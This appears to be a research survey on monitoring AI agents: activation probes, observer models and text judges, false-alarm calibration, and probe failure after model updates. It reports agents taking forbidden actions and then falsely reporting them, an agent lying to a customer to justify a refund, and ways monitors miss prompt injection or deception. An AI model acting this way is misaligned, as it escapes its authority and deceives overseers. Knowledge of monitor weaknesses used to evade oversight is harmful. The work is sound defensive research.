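The spare matters because, if the only observer fails, the firm must either stop its agents or let them run without an observer. In the second arrangement, the GPUs are in use for just 6% of the hours the firm rents them. A firm with 100,000 tasks a day would need about 12 GPUs on average, or perhaps 27 to cover busy hours and include a few spares, and would pay less, about 2 cents per task.

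For the smaller firm, 14 cents is about the price of 15,000 tokens of reasoning from a rented judge at $10 per million. An observer is therefore not obviously cheaper than a judge at low volumes, even though it generates no text.

### Probing a model that already works as a judge

The comparison changes if the firm already hosts an open-weight model as a text judge, because the judge's forward pass also produces activations. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) measured the computation needed to judge single agent actions with Qwen3.8-27B. The judge wrote an average of 1,823 reasoning tokens per call. Even with the transcript cached, a call needed 1.1 to 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations, and by their figures the reasoning accounted for roughly 70% to 85% of these. Their probe needed at most 1.3 × 10⁵ operations.

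On one H100 GPU, a call to the judge took 33 seconds, while a forward pass to score an action with the probe took 32 to 97 milliseconds. Most of the difference comes from generating the judge's written answer. A judge that output only one word would need almost the same compute as an observer of the same size, since both have to process the transcript.

A firm can run both monitors while processing the transcript only once. The engine processes the instructions and the transcript, the probe scores the activations, and the model writes a verdict only if the score is uncertain. The operator should keep the wording of the instructions fixed, both to reuse the cache and because changing the prompt can make the probe less accurate. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), probes for a trivia task lost more accuracy when the prompt was shortened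 than when they were transferred to a different model.

### What an observer can pick up

An observer's activations encode only its own reading of the transcript, so they can't reveal an intention that left no trace there. They may still contain a useful judgment. For example, if an agent's action breaks a rule that appeared 40,000 tokens earlier, a probe could detect the violation without the observer having to write it out, but only if the observer is capable enough to connect the action with the rule.

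An 8-billion-parameter model may not be capable enough to serve as the observer. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested whether lightweight detectors can tell if a text complies with a rule, using data in which superficial cues didn't reveal the answer. Most scored at or barely above chance. A probe trained directly on this data did best with Qwen3-8B, reaching an AUROC of 0.670. It classified all four cases in a related group correctly 11% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. An operator that picks the 8% observer over the 27% one to save money could easily end up with a monitor that doesn't recognize what the rules require.

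### What the agent's own activations reveal

Knowing what the agent's activations offer helps a firm judge what it loses by reading an observer's instead. Fayyazi and colleagues tested this with CAPE-Bench, a set of 24 task templates with mock tools. Each task has two versions that differ in a single fact. In one task, the user wants a smaller cloud bill, and stopping a development cluster would achieve it. The agent is allowed to stop the cluster in the authorized version, but in the unauthorized version a lookup shows that another team has reserved it and that the agent is not allowed to stop it.

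The agents were four open-weight models: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and gpt-oss-20b. Even after reading the decisive fact, they took the forbidden action in 2% to 13% of episodes, depending on the model. In one episode, Muse stopped the cluster, then asked for permission as if the cluster were still running, was refused, and reported that it had been unable to stop it. Asking for permission after acting was a good sign of a false report. Among 1,081 violations, the final report was false in 70% of cases where the agent had done this and in 8% of the others.

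The probe is linear and averages scores from five layers of the agent. To forecast a violation, it reads the activations after the agent has finished its reasoning but before it writes the tool call. Its harmless training examples include authorized versions of the same actions, so it can't succeed just by recognising risky commands.

The researchers compared it with two monitors that read text. One is a simple classifier trained on word frequencies in their own labelled transcripts. The other is the Qwen3.8 judge, which also saw the agent's reasoning but had no training for the task. The table gives the AUROC of each. In the violation rows, the judge was scored on only part of the data.

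| Task | Probe on the agent | Trained text classifier | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast a violation right after the agent reads the fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Tell a violation from the agent's other actions, just before it acts | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| Tell a violation from the same action when authorized | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| Forecast a false report | 0.715 | 0.786 | 0.656 |
| Forecast a false report when the agent has instructions to keep permissions out of its reasoning | 0.809 | 0.777 | 0.652 |

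The paper's results on internal access are mixed, although its title suggests a large advantage. The probe has a real but small lead right after the agent reads the fact, and 0.580 is too close to chance to be much use. Just before the action, the text monitors did slightly better at the hardest comparison, in which only the authorization differs. A firm without the agent's weights loses little accuracy at that point if it can see the agent's reasoning. Where the provider hides that reasoning, as OpenAI does, losing it could matter more than losing the activations.

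The probe has a clearer advantage over the judge on false reports when the agent has a reason to hide something, but its lead over the trained text classifier is only 0.03, which could be chance. In a further comparison on three of the agents, with thresholds set for 10% false alarms, a combination of probes caught 60% of the 65 false reports, the trained classifier 55%, and the judge 11%. The classifier is far cheaper than any observer and needs only transcripts, so a firm with enough labelled cases should try one before renting GPUs for an observer.

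Fayyazi and colleagues also used the probe to prevent violations. At the first alarm in an episode, they pushed the agent's activations in a direction that made violations less likely and had it rewrite the step. After later alarms, they asked an approver before running the action. For Gemma-4, this cut the share of unauthorized episodes with a violation from 70% to 9% without reducing the authorized work it completed. For gpt-oss, the share fell only from 78% to 60%. A firm that rents its agent can't change the activations, but it can hold a tool call and ask for approval when any monitor raises an alarm.

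### Before the decisive fact appears

A monitor limited to the agent's context cannot detect some violations when they happen. In the cloud-bill task, for example, an agent might stop the cluster without looking up who had reserved it. Fayyazi and colleagues prove that no such monitor can then tell whether the shutdown was authorized.

Let $C_t$ be everything in the agent's context up to step $t$, and suppose the decisive fact has not yet appeared. The two versions start with the same task, tools and random seed, so the agent's first action is the same in both. The tools return the same result, because the first difference between the versions is by definition the decisive fact. The agent's second action is therefore the same too, and so on up to step $t$. Since $C_t$ has the same distribution in both versions, any monitor $M$ that takes it as input satisfies

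$$\Pr[M(C_t) = \text{alarm} \mid \text{unauthorized}] = \Pr[M(C_t) = \text{alarm} \mid \text{authorized}]$$

A monitor that flags 30% of the unauthorized cases will also flag 30% of the authorized ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Gao argues that this applies to probes as well as judges, because the agent's weights are the same in both versions. In Gao's tests, monitors had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.51 on violations that came before the fact, which is consistent with the proof.

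A monitor can still flag that the agent is about to stop a cluster without checking who uses it, and many operators would want that alarm in both versions. The monitor can also look up the fact outside the agent's context. Fayyazi and colleagues built such a check into a gate that holds risky actions. With an observer reading gpt-oss, the gate covered 95% of the violations in which the agent hadn't seen the fact. A firm with a closed agent can build the same check, since it requires access to the firm's own systems, not to the model. When the agent hasn't seen the fact, looking it up will help much more than improving the probe.

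### One model reading another

The same gate produced the most encouraging result for observers. When Qwen3.8 read gpt-oss's transcripts, a probe on Qwen3.8's activations reached an AUROC of 0.86 at detecting violations that followed the decisive fact, compared with 0.78 for a probe on gpt-oss's own activations.

Fayyazi and colleagues compared both results with a placebo, a control that should score low if the probe detects what they intended. The self-reading probe barely beat its placebo, which scored 0.76, while the observer beat its placebo by 0.28. They don't define the placebo, so it is hard to tell what the comparison rules out or why one placebo scored so much higher than the other.

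An observer could plausibly beat self-reading if it is more capable than the agent. gpt-oss is fairly small, and in a separate test, researchers could recover the decisive fact from its activations in only 3% of the violations where it had read that fact. The fact was still in the transcript, where a more capable observer could use it. However, self-reading can probably do better than 0.78. The later probe in the table above flagged 84% to 98% of violations in each of the four agents, including gpt-oss, while flagging 7% to 14% of authorized actions.

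The observer, Qwen3.8, also used roughly seven times as much computation to read each token as the agent, gpt-oss, because it uses about 25.6 billion parameters per token and gpt-oss about 3.6 billion. Anyone running gpt-oss has its weights and can read its activations without a separate observer. An observer makes more economic sense for a large closed agent, but it is then usually the weaker model.

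The probe performed poorly in that case. Qwen3.8 read published transcripts of four closed agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini, working for a simulated airline. The transcripts contained 894 actions that changed the airline's records, 227 of which violated the airline's policy. The probe, trained only on CAPE-Bench, detected these violations with an AUROC of 0.59 (confidence interval 0.50 to 0.70) and failed the preregistered test. Its AUROC was somewhat higher, at 0.68, on the 60 violations where the agent had first told the customer something false to justify the action, but that difference could be due to chance.

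A text judge had found those 60 cases. In one, Claude told a customer that a three-day-old booking was less than 24 hours old, then cancelled it with a full refund. The judge was prompted to look for false justifications like this, and it flagged 26% of the forbidden actions and none of the 667 permitted ones. The researchers used it to measure how often agents give such justifications, and it might do worse as a live monitor. Still, a firm with a closed agent would probably get more from asking a judge one specific question than from using this probe.

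The probe might have done better if it had been trained on airline transcripts. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, the CAPE-Bench probe almost never raised an alarm when an agent followed an instruction that claimed to come from the user. The probe detects actions that the agent believes are unauthorized, and the agent seemed to believe these instructions were genuine. Retraining the probe on tool calls from 29 AgentDojo tasks raised its AUROC for gpt-oss from 0.60 to 0.95. That probe read the agent's own activations, so the result doesn't show that an observer would improve as much. But it suggests that a firm should train its observer's probe on its own agent's transcripts before deciding against using an observer.

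### An observer with the agent's own weights

The experiments so far don't show how much depends on the two models being the same. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tests this with an observer that answers questions in words instead of passing its activations to a probe. The observer is an extra role inside the assistant's own model, Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers trained it on about 50,000 questions and answers. Half asked how the assistant would respond to a prompt, and half asked about a response that a hidden instruction had shaped. They also trained two larger models on the same questions about Qwen.

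They then tested all of these on five kinds of misconduct: sycophancy, wrong answers given under pressure from a harmful request, reward hacking, false claims such as "I am human", and numerical estimates that shift with irrelevant stakes. They computed each score from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers.

| Monitor | Shares the assistant's weights | Trained on the questions | Mean AUROC |
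|---|---|---|---|
| Observer role in Qwen3.6-27B | Yes | Yes | 0.907 |
| Qwen3.6-27B reading the transcript as ordinary text | Yes | No | 0.793 |
| GLM-5.3 as text judge | No | No | 0.828 |
| Inkling-Small | No | Yes | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | No | Yes | 0.647 |

An appendix gives a slightly lower best score for Inkling-Small, 0.663. With either score, the model that shares the assistant's weights did far better than the two larger models with the same training. The researchers conclude that access to the assistant's internals helps.

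GLM-5.3's score makes that conclusion less certain. It had neither the weights nor the training, yet it beat both trained outsiders by a wide margin. The difference is most striking on the false claims, where GLM-5.3 scored 0.995, compared with 0.575 to 0.627 across training runs for Inkling-Small and 0.524 to 0.599 for Nemotron. Noticing that a chatbot has called itself a "flesh-and-blood player" doesn't require Qwen's weights, so something other than missing access must have held these two models back. The training or the answer format may have suited them poorly. Their scores before training would help settle this, but the paper doesn't give them.

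For a firm without access to its agent's weights, training an outside model to predict the agent may be a poor use of money, and a strong judge is a better place to start. When the observer role reasoned before answering, its advantage over GLM-5.3 disappeared (0.823 against 0.822). The tests also provide little evidence about long agent tasks, because most of the transcripts were short chats without visible reasoning, and the reward-hacking test had only 40 items, each showing a single step by the assistant.

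Shared weights probably matter for sycophancy and shifted estimates, where the observer role had its largest leads. Whether an answer is sycophantic depends on what the assistant would have answered if the user hadn't given an opinion. The transcript doesn't contain that answer, but a model with the same weights may be able to predict it.

A firm that rents its agent can also find out by querying the agent again. The researchers created their sycophancy labels this way, putting each question to the assistant 15 times without the user's opinion and five times with it. Through an API, a firm could resend an agent's transcript with one suspicious passage removed and see whether the proposed tool call changes, without executing either call. This requires at least one more call to the agent with a long history, so it suits only actions important enough to hold. But it tests the closed model's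 behavior directly, while an open-weight observer can only predict that behavior from the text.

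## From a probe score to a usable alarm, and the cost of upkeep

A good AUROC isn't enough for a usable alarm, because an operator has to choose one threshold and deal with the false alarms it produces. The operator's workload depends on how many tasks have false alarms. If a monitor wrongly stops an agent at step 12 of 50, someone has to investigate, even if it raises no alarm at the other 49 steps. Yet published false positive rates are often measured over smaller units than a task, such as prompts, messages or dataset rows.

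### How false alarms add up over a task

False alarms add up over a task in the same way as a cascade's escalations. If a monitor checks a harmless task $n$ times and each check independently raises a false alarm with probability $p$, all of them stay quiet with probability $(1-p)^n$. The share of harmless tasks with at least one alarm is therefore

$$R = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Gao calculates this for a rate of 5% per check. Over five checks, 22.6% of harmless tasks raise an alarm, and over ten checks 40.1% do. For the 50-step agent used as an example earlier, it would be 92%. An operator with a fixed budget per task can turn the formula around:

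$$p = 1 - (1-R)^{1/n}$$

To keep the false positive rate for a whole task at 5%, each check can have a false positive rate of about 0.51% if the task has ten checks, or about 0.10% if it has 50. A probe's detection rate at a 5% false positive rate per row is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform on a long agent task.

*AgentDecept* (2026) shows how fast detection can fall as the threshold rises. It tested a falsification probe on an observer model, GLM-4.7-Flash, that read transcripts of Gemini agents. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of bad trajectories at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. If harmless tasks had 20 turns each and the alarms were independent, the 1% threshold would flag 18.2% of harmless tasks, close to the 18.9% of bad trajectories it caught.

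Real alarms are seldom independent. Like escalations, they may come at every step of one task and never in another. If all ten checks of a task always agree, the task rate stays at 5%. If no task ever raises more than one alarm, ten checks at 5% flag half of all harmless tasks. Gao gives the general limits as

$$p \le R \le \min(1, np)$$

Steps within a task are similar, so their alarms probably cluster, and the figure that assumes independence is more likely to be too high than too low. Instead of assuming independence, the operator can record the highest score in each harmless task and set the threshold from those scores, as Gao does. Each task then contributes one number, which already reflects any dependence between its steps.

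False alarms also compound for a text judge that runs after every step, but not for one that checks each task only once, after it finishes.

### How many harmless tasks a threshold needs

Suppose the operator collects $m$ harmless tasks and sets the threshold at the highest score on any of them, so that only a higher score raises an alarm. How sure can the operator be that the false alarm rate will stay within a budget $\alpha$?

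Let $t$ be the score that exactly a share $\alpha$ of all harmless tasks exceed. The threshold is too low only if every one of the $m$ tasks happened to score below $t$. Each does so with probability $1-\alpha$, so the probability of this bad luck is $(1-\alpha)^m$. Keeping it at or below $\delta$ requires

$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

At 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), a budget of 5% needs at least 59 harmless tasks, 1% needs 299, and 0.1% needs 2,995. A customer would use the same arithmetic to test a provider's probe.

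These numbers are minimums. With 59 tasks, the threshold has to be the highest score, and one odd harmless task can push it so high that the monitor misses most misconduct. With 93 tasks, the operator can use the second-highest score at the same confidence. The formula covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would pass.

The tasks have to be independent, so the amount of agent data can be misleading. Sixty tasks of 50 steps give 3,000 scores, apparently enough to certify a rate of 0.1% per step. But the steps of one task share a user, a codebase and a system prompt. If one codebase contains a file that sets off the probe, alarms will occur throughout that task and in none of the others. The 3,000 scores come from only 60 situations, and near-copies of a task add little. In Gao's test of a web-browsing agent, the calibration data covered only 23 independent harmless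 task templates, fewer than the 29 needed even for a 10% false positive budget. Under Gao's rules, the monitor therefore got no threshold and raised no alarms, which Gao doesn't count as a false positive rate of zero.

The derivation doesn't depend on activations, so text judges need just as many tasks. If a judge's scores are coarse, they also limit which false positive rates the operator can choose. Suppose a judge rates conduct from 1 to 10, and 3% of harmless tasks get an 8 and 1% get a 9 or 10. The operator can choose a false positive rate of 4% or 1%, but nothing in between.

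Someone also has to check that the harmless tasks really are harmless. If one task in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 2,995 has a 26% chance of containing at least one. A good monitor would give that task a very high score, which would then become the threshold. Reading the few highest-scoring tasks in the sample should be enough to prevent this.

### When the agent's work changes

The guarantee holds only if future tasks come from the same population as the calibration tasks. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds for jailbreak detectors on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. That is more than enough prompts for their 5% false-alarm budget. But at those thresholds, a linear probe on Llama-2-7B flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts written by real users. Another detector, which compares a prompt's activations with those of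 stored harmless and harmful examples, flagged 12% to 27% across four models. *Beyond AUROC* recommends setting thresholds on traffic similar to the deployment's.

Even a threshold set on the right traffic can become inaccurate as that traffic changes. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studied monitors meant to detect groups of accounts trying to copy a model through its API. With thresholds set on early weeks, the monitors flagged 12% of later harmless weeks instead of the intended 1%. Simulating new weeks by resampling individual accounts didn't help, because it broke up the clusters and trends in real traffic. Resampling whole past weeks worked better, but only one of the tests then stayed close to 1%. These monitors use queries rather than activations, so this drift isn't limited to probes.

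A detector whose scores shift between deployments may still work once it has a new threshold. *SpecGuard* (2026), which looks for backdoors (hidden triggers in a model), found that scores for harmless cases shifted between chat, mathematics, coding and summarization, but harmful cases still stood out in all four. It recommends adjusting the threshold for each deployment instead of training a new detector.

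A new threshold doesn't help if the probe no longer ranks false answers above honest ones. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions under a system prompt that asked for either honest or false answers, and the probes separated the two with an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a poet. The mean AUROC fell to 0.652 for the smallest model, 0.759 and 0.609 for the middle two, and 0.485 for the largest, which is slightly worse than chance.

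With four of the styles added to its training data, the largest model's probe reached 0.983 on the four left out. Kumar concludes that the weakness came from narrow training data, but the new probe also read a different layer. At that layer, a probe trained without the extra styles already scored 0.921 on the same four, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the change of layer. Probes at both layers had scored almost perfectly on the original data, so an operator can't choose between layers by testing on clean examples alone.

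Kumar's probes also transferred badly between kinds of deception. On the largest model, the probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's beliefs, so it mostly ranked the honest answers as more deceptive. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite its instructions. The probe scored these as high as real lies, so it may have learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, which an agent that deceives on its own initiative wouldn't have received.

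An operator should therefore budget for labelled examples of each kind of misconduct, in several styles and at realistic lengths. Length matters because, as described earlier, some of Google DeepMind's probes missed nearly every attack in long prompts. The operator should also retest the probe when the agent gets a new tool, since a database tool that returns pages of error messages, for instance, could raise the scores of ordinary tasks. All of these results concern accidental changes, and someone who deliberately tries to evade a monitor can make its error rates much worse.

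### What a model update does to a probe

When an operator updates the agent's model, the same text produces different activations, so a probe trained on the old model may stop working. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) calls such a probe stale and tests how often this happens. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four purposes, froze them, and applied them after 12 kinds of update. The tests covered six layers and five training runs for each probe, and produced 2,520 results.

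Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, did little damage to the probes. Their AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases. It fell that much in 43% of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and in 54% when the model was quantized before fine-tuning. About one in seven probes on fine-tuned models ended with an AUROC below 0.70, compared with none of the 840 probes on models that were only quantized.

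The probe's purpose mattered almost as much as the update. Probes for private information had a large drop in 57% of cases, while probes that separate unsafe requests from similar-sounding safe ones had one in only 8%. In a small additional test, probes that read the model's response lost more than those that read the prompt (0.082 against 0.030). This is a concern for monitoring agents, because much of what they do wrong is in their own output. Small drops in AUROC also came with larger losses in detection at strict thresholds. For probes that detect high-stakes requests, the median AUROC fell by 0.014, but the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell by almost 12 percentage points.

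*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) seems to contradict this. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to much more heavily trained successors. Some successors were chat models, and others had been trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. On prompts from outside the training set, AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053, so some probes improved.

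The two studies are probably more similar than they appear. Tsatsos used the XSTest prompts for training, and Duan used them for the probes that best survived a model update. Tsatsos' probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A probe can survive an update partly because it reacts to alarming language, which the new model represents in much the same way as the old one, so its survival does little to reassure an operator who wants to detect misconduct.

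### The threshold can fail before the ranking does

An update can make a probe's threshold unsuitable even if the probe still ranks trajectories in the same order. In the first section's example of four harmful and ten harmless trajectories, adding 2 to every score would leave the AUROC at 0.90. But with the threshold still at 7, the monitor would flag two harmless trajectories instead of one.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, looked for this in 16 updates between public models. They trained probes for harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and changed neither after the update. In the worst case, going from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version raised the false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. Going from version 0.1 of the chat model to 0.2 instead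 made the probe flag fewer prompts, and its detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. An operator could easily mistake the drop in alarms for good news. None of these probes had gone stale by Duan's criteria.

Most operators won't replace a deployed base model with a chat model, so the half of the study that covered mainly new versions of chat models and later training steps is closer to ordinary practice. In that half, the false positive rate at least doubled or halved in three of nine cases. This was better than in the other half, but the two halves also differed in data and prompt format, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the less drastic updates. After 25 steps of fine-tuning on a safety dataset, the false positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after the same amount of general instruction data. Updates meant to make an agent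 safer may therefore be the most likely to disrupt its monitor. Moving the same model to a different type of GPU changed the false positive rate by at most 0.3% of its value.

Fixing the threshold is fairly easy. The operator keeps a set of harmless prompts, runs them through the new model, and resets the threshold. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought Shire and Kim's false positive rates to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target, without any new labels. To check whether a new threshold is needed, the operator can count how many stored prompts now score above the old one. That count flagged 94% of the cases where the false positive rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a check based on AUROC, and wrongly flagged 11% of the other cases.

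Resetting the threshold doesn't restore lost detection. Duan tried to restore it with realignment, which runs the same unlabelled text through the old and updated models and fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, so that the old probe works on them. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but by a lenient test that counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. In Shire and Kim's tests of two versions of the method, the simpler one left the false positive rate well off target in every case, so an operator would still have to reset the threshold. Training a new probe on the updated model is more thorough, and in Duan's tests it recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

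*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* explores a way to avoid some of this retraining. It describes each activation by its relation to a set of anchor examples, and a probe takes that description as input instead of the raw activation. Its test on model updates used fine-tuning on only 256 or 512 examples, so it doesn't show how well such probes would work after a major release.

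None of these repairs addresses the problem that a new agent may work differently from the old one. The stored examples in the studies are mostly prompts, which stay the same when the model changes. An agent's trajectory also includes its own messages and tool calls, so replaying old trajectories through a new model shows how the probe reacts to the old agent's work. The operator can use a replay as a quick first check, but needs trajectories from the new agent to set the final threshold.

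### What a text judge needs instead

Duan notes that text monitors are easier to reuse across models because they read only prompts and outputs. A text judge can read a new agent's transcripts on the first day. It still needs upkeep, because the new agent may write longer explanations or use its tools in a different order, which can shift the judge's scores. The judge can also change, especially if the firm rents it and the provider retires the model.

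An observer falls between the two. The firm decides when to replace the observer, so an update to the agent changes the text the observer reads but not how the observer computes activations.

| What changes | Probe on the agent | Probe on an observer | Text judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's model | Test detection, realign or retrain if needed, set a new threshold | Test on new transcripts, set a new threshold if needed | Test on new transcripts, set a new threshold if needed |
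| Quantization of the agent | Quick test of detection and threshold | Usually nothing, unless behavior changes | Usually nothing, unless behavior changes |
| Tools or task length | New harmless tasks, perhaps new examples of misconduct | New harmless tasks, perhaps new examples of misconduct | New harmless tasks, perhaps a new prompt |
| The monitor's own model | Same as the agent's model | Retrain the probe, set a new threshold | Rerun labelled cases, set a new threshold |

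The judge's advantage is largest when the agent's model changes often but its tasks stay the same. If the tasks change as well, all three monitors need new harmless examples, and collecting them may take longer than retraining a probe.

### Labels, shadow running and review

The computing costs of upkeep are small. Suppose a firm hosts a 70-billion-parameter agent and replays 299 harmless trajectories of 100,000 tokens each after an update. At the GPU speed and price assumed in the observer example, this takes about 6 GPU-hours and costs $17. Replaying 2,995 trajectories costs about $170.

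Labels cost much more. If a person needs 15 minutes to judge a trajectory and is paid $60 an hour, 500 labelled trajectories cost $7,500. A label describes what the agent did in that trajectory, so it remains valid when the firm replays the text through a new model. Unless the firm reuses its labels, as Tsatsos points out, retraining for each release means collecting labelled prompts again as well as extracting activations and fitting the probe. With reuse, the firm mainly has to pay for examples of new behavior, plus the storage and permissions needed to keep the old ones.

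Before the firm acts on a new threshold, it should run the monitor in shadow mode, as Anthropic did with its own probe for a month. At 1,000 tasks a day, collecting 2,995 tasks takes three days, which is too short to show how traffic varies from week to week. But if the firm updated its agent every month and ran a month-long shadow test after each update, it would never get to use the probe. It could instead test the next model before release, or rely on a text judge during the shadow test, though using a judge would mean maintaining it too.

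Human review is likely to be the largest regular expense. Gao explicitly does not measure it, so the figures below are only illustrative. They assume 1,000 tasks a day, nearly all harmless, and ten minutes of review per false alarm at $60 an hour.

| False alarms per harmless task | Minimum harmless tasks to set the threshold | False alarms per day | Review time per day | Review cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
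| 5% | 59 | 50 | 8.3 hours | 50 cents |
| 1% | 299 | 10 | 1.7 hours | 10 cents |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1 | 10 minutes | 1 cent |

The observer for a firm of this size cost 14 cents per task when it moved idle caches to CPU memory. Lowering the false positive rate from 5% to 1% would save 40 cents per task, more than the observer costs to run. Assuming 50-step tasks and independent errors, a firm that mistook a 5% rate per step for a 5% rate per task could face over 900 false alarms a day, which would take more than 150 hours to review.

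A text judge could reduce the review cost by reading the flagged tasks first, as in a cascade, but reviewers would never see harmful tasks that the judge cleared by mistake.

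## How much white-box access adds over a text judge

The value of white-box access is how many more harmful cases an operator would catch by adding activations to a text monitor, at a false alarm rate the operator can tolerate. Published estimates range from slightly below zero to 26 percentage points.

In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) compared monitoring with and without access to a model's internals. They proposed evaluating deception probes by the improvement, which they called a black-to-white performance boost. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the probes' advantage as weak.

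### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Let $\text{TPR}_{T}(\alpha)$ be a text monitor's true positive rate at a false positive rate of $\alpha$, and let $\text{TPR}_{T+A}(\alpha)$ be that of a monitor that uses both the text and the activations. The increment is

$$\Delta(\alpha) = \text{TPR}_{T+A}(\alpha) - \text{TPR}_{T}(\alpha)$$

Measuring what white-box access adds requires scoring both monitors on the same cases and at the same moment in each case. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) tested monitors on agents that had read a planted instruction and were about to call a tool. Once the agent had written its tool call, a simple list of unsafe tools identified every unsafe action. A probe that reads the agent two steps earlier can't match that accuracy, but it gives an earlier warning.

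A fair comparison also gives the text monitor all the text that an operator would have. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to detect lies by four open-weight models. A system prompt told each model to answer truthfully or to deceive, but the text side of the comparison received only the question and the reply. Access to one hidden layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average. The researchers acknowledge that the activations could reflect the instruction to deceive, which a text judge could also have used if it had been given the system prompt.

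Finally, a comparison should state how many labelled examples and how much computation and prompt writing each side may use. In the same experiment, the gap between monitors with and without a hidden layer was about 0.19 with 100 labelled transcripts and about 0.08 with 3,000, so a researcher who collected only 100 would have reported more than twice the benefit.

Gao lists these conditions along with the alarm unit, the calibration data and the separation of near-copies between training and test. A probe that ranks new cases well shows only that the activations it reads contain usable information. To show that it adds predictive value, it must beat a competitive text monitor by more than chance would explain. Showing that it works as an alarm also requires the calibration described earlier and enough harmful cases to measure detection.

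### How a weak text baseline inflates the increment

Sinha's experiment shows how much the choice of text monitor can matter. Qwen2.5-7B worked on simulated office tasks from AgentDojo, and the monitors predicted whether it would follow a planted instruction. It made an unsafe tool call in 141 of the 240 attacked cases. A probe that read the model's activations before the call had an AUROC of 0.853. The table compares this probe with three text monitors on the same cases.

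| Text monitor | AUROC | Apparent gain from the probe |
|---|---|---|
| The same Qwen model, asked how likely it is to comply | 0.615 | +0.238 |
| Naive Bayes classifier on the words in the context | 0.793 | +0.060 |
| Logistic regression on weighted counts of words and word pairs | 0.855 | −0.002 |

Every row uses the same probe. Reporting only the first row would make internal access appear to have a large advantage, even though a classifier that takes almost no compute to run does equally well. The Qwen judge was at a disadvantage because it had no training examples, while the probe and both classifiers learned from the same labelled cases. A larger judge might also have done better, since Sinha tested only the 7-billion-parameter agent judging itself.

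### Why an unlimited reader gains nothing from activations

Gao's point that a model computes its activations by a fixed function gives a reason to expect small increments over a strong text monitor. Let $O$ be every token the agent has read or written so far, $W$ its weights and $A$ its activations. Then

$$A = f(O, W)$$

For someone who knows both $O$ and $W$, there is only one value that $A$ can have. Seeing it can't change their estimate of whether the agent will misbehave. If $Y$ stands for misconduct, this means

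$$I(Y; A \mid O, W) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which learning $A$ would reduce uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already knows $O$ and $W$. It also follows that no probe can beat the best possible text monitor. If a probe applies the rule $h(A)$, a text monitor can apply the rule $h(f(O, W))$ and give exactly the same scores.

The randomness in an agent's output doesn't affect the argument, because tokens the engine has already sampled are part of $O$ and tokens it hasn't yet sampled have had no effect on $A$. Gao gives a version of this proof for a model with fixed weights, and stresses that a real text model may not be able to learn $f$ from the available examples.

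### Judges that know less or compute less

A text judge usually doesn't know the agent's weights, so activations can tell it something new. But they can't tell it more than the weights would:

$$I(Y; A \mid O) \le I(Y; W \mid O)$$

This is because someone who knew the weights could also compute the activations. The bound shows for which kinds of misconduct white-box access could add something over a text judge. Access could help determine whether "I don't know" is a lie, because that depends on what the model knows, which is in the weights. Knowing the weights wouldn't help identify a request for medical advice, since that depends only on the message.

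EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested judges on this kind of lie. It chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it got wrong every time, then paired every question with the same denial of knowledge. Three judges still separated the lies from the honest denials, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. The judges seem to have used their own knowledge as a guide to Gemma's. Whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer a question correctly predicted which denials were lies even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models learn from much the same text, so a judge can partly guess what another model's weights contain.

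Activations can also reveal this kind of lie, though not reliably. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) gave models questions they could answer and questions nobody could, and added the same scripted denial after each. They used the difference between the average activations for the two groups as a direction for hidden knowledge. When they tested it on identically worded denials about hazardous topics, some of them lies, the AUROC was 0.793 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.840 for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Randomly chosen directions reached as high as 0.733 and 0.755, so the gain was modest. The direction barely beat random ones on Qwen2.5-72B and did not beat them on Gemma-3-27B, where there were only 34 lies.

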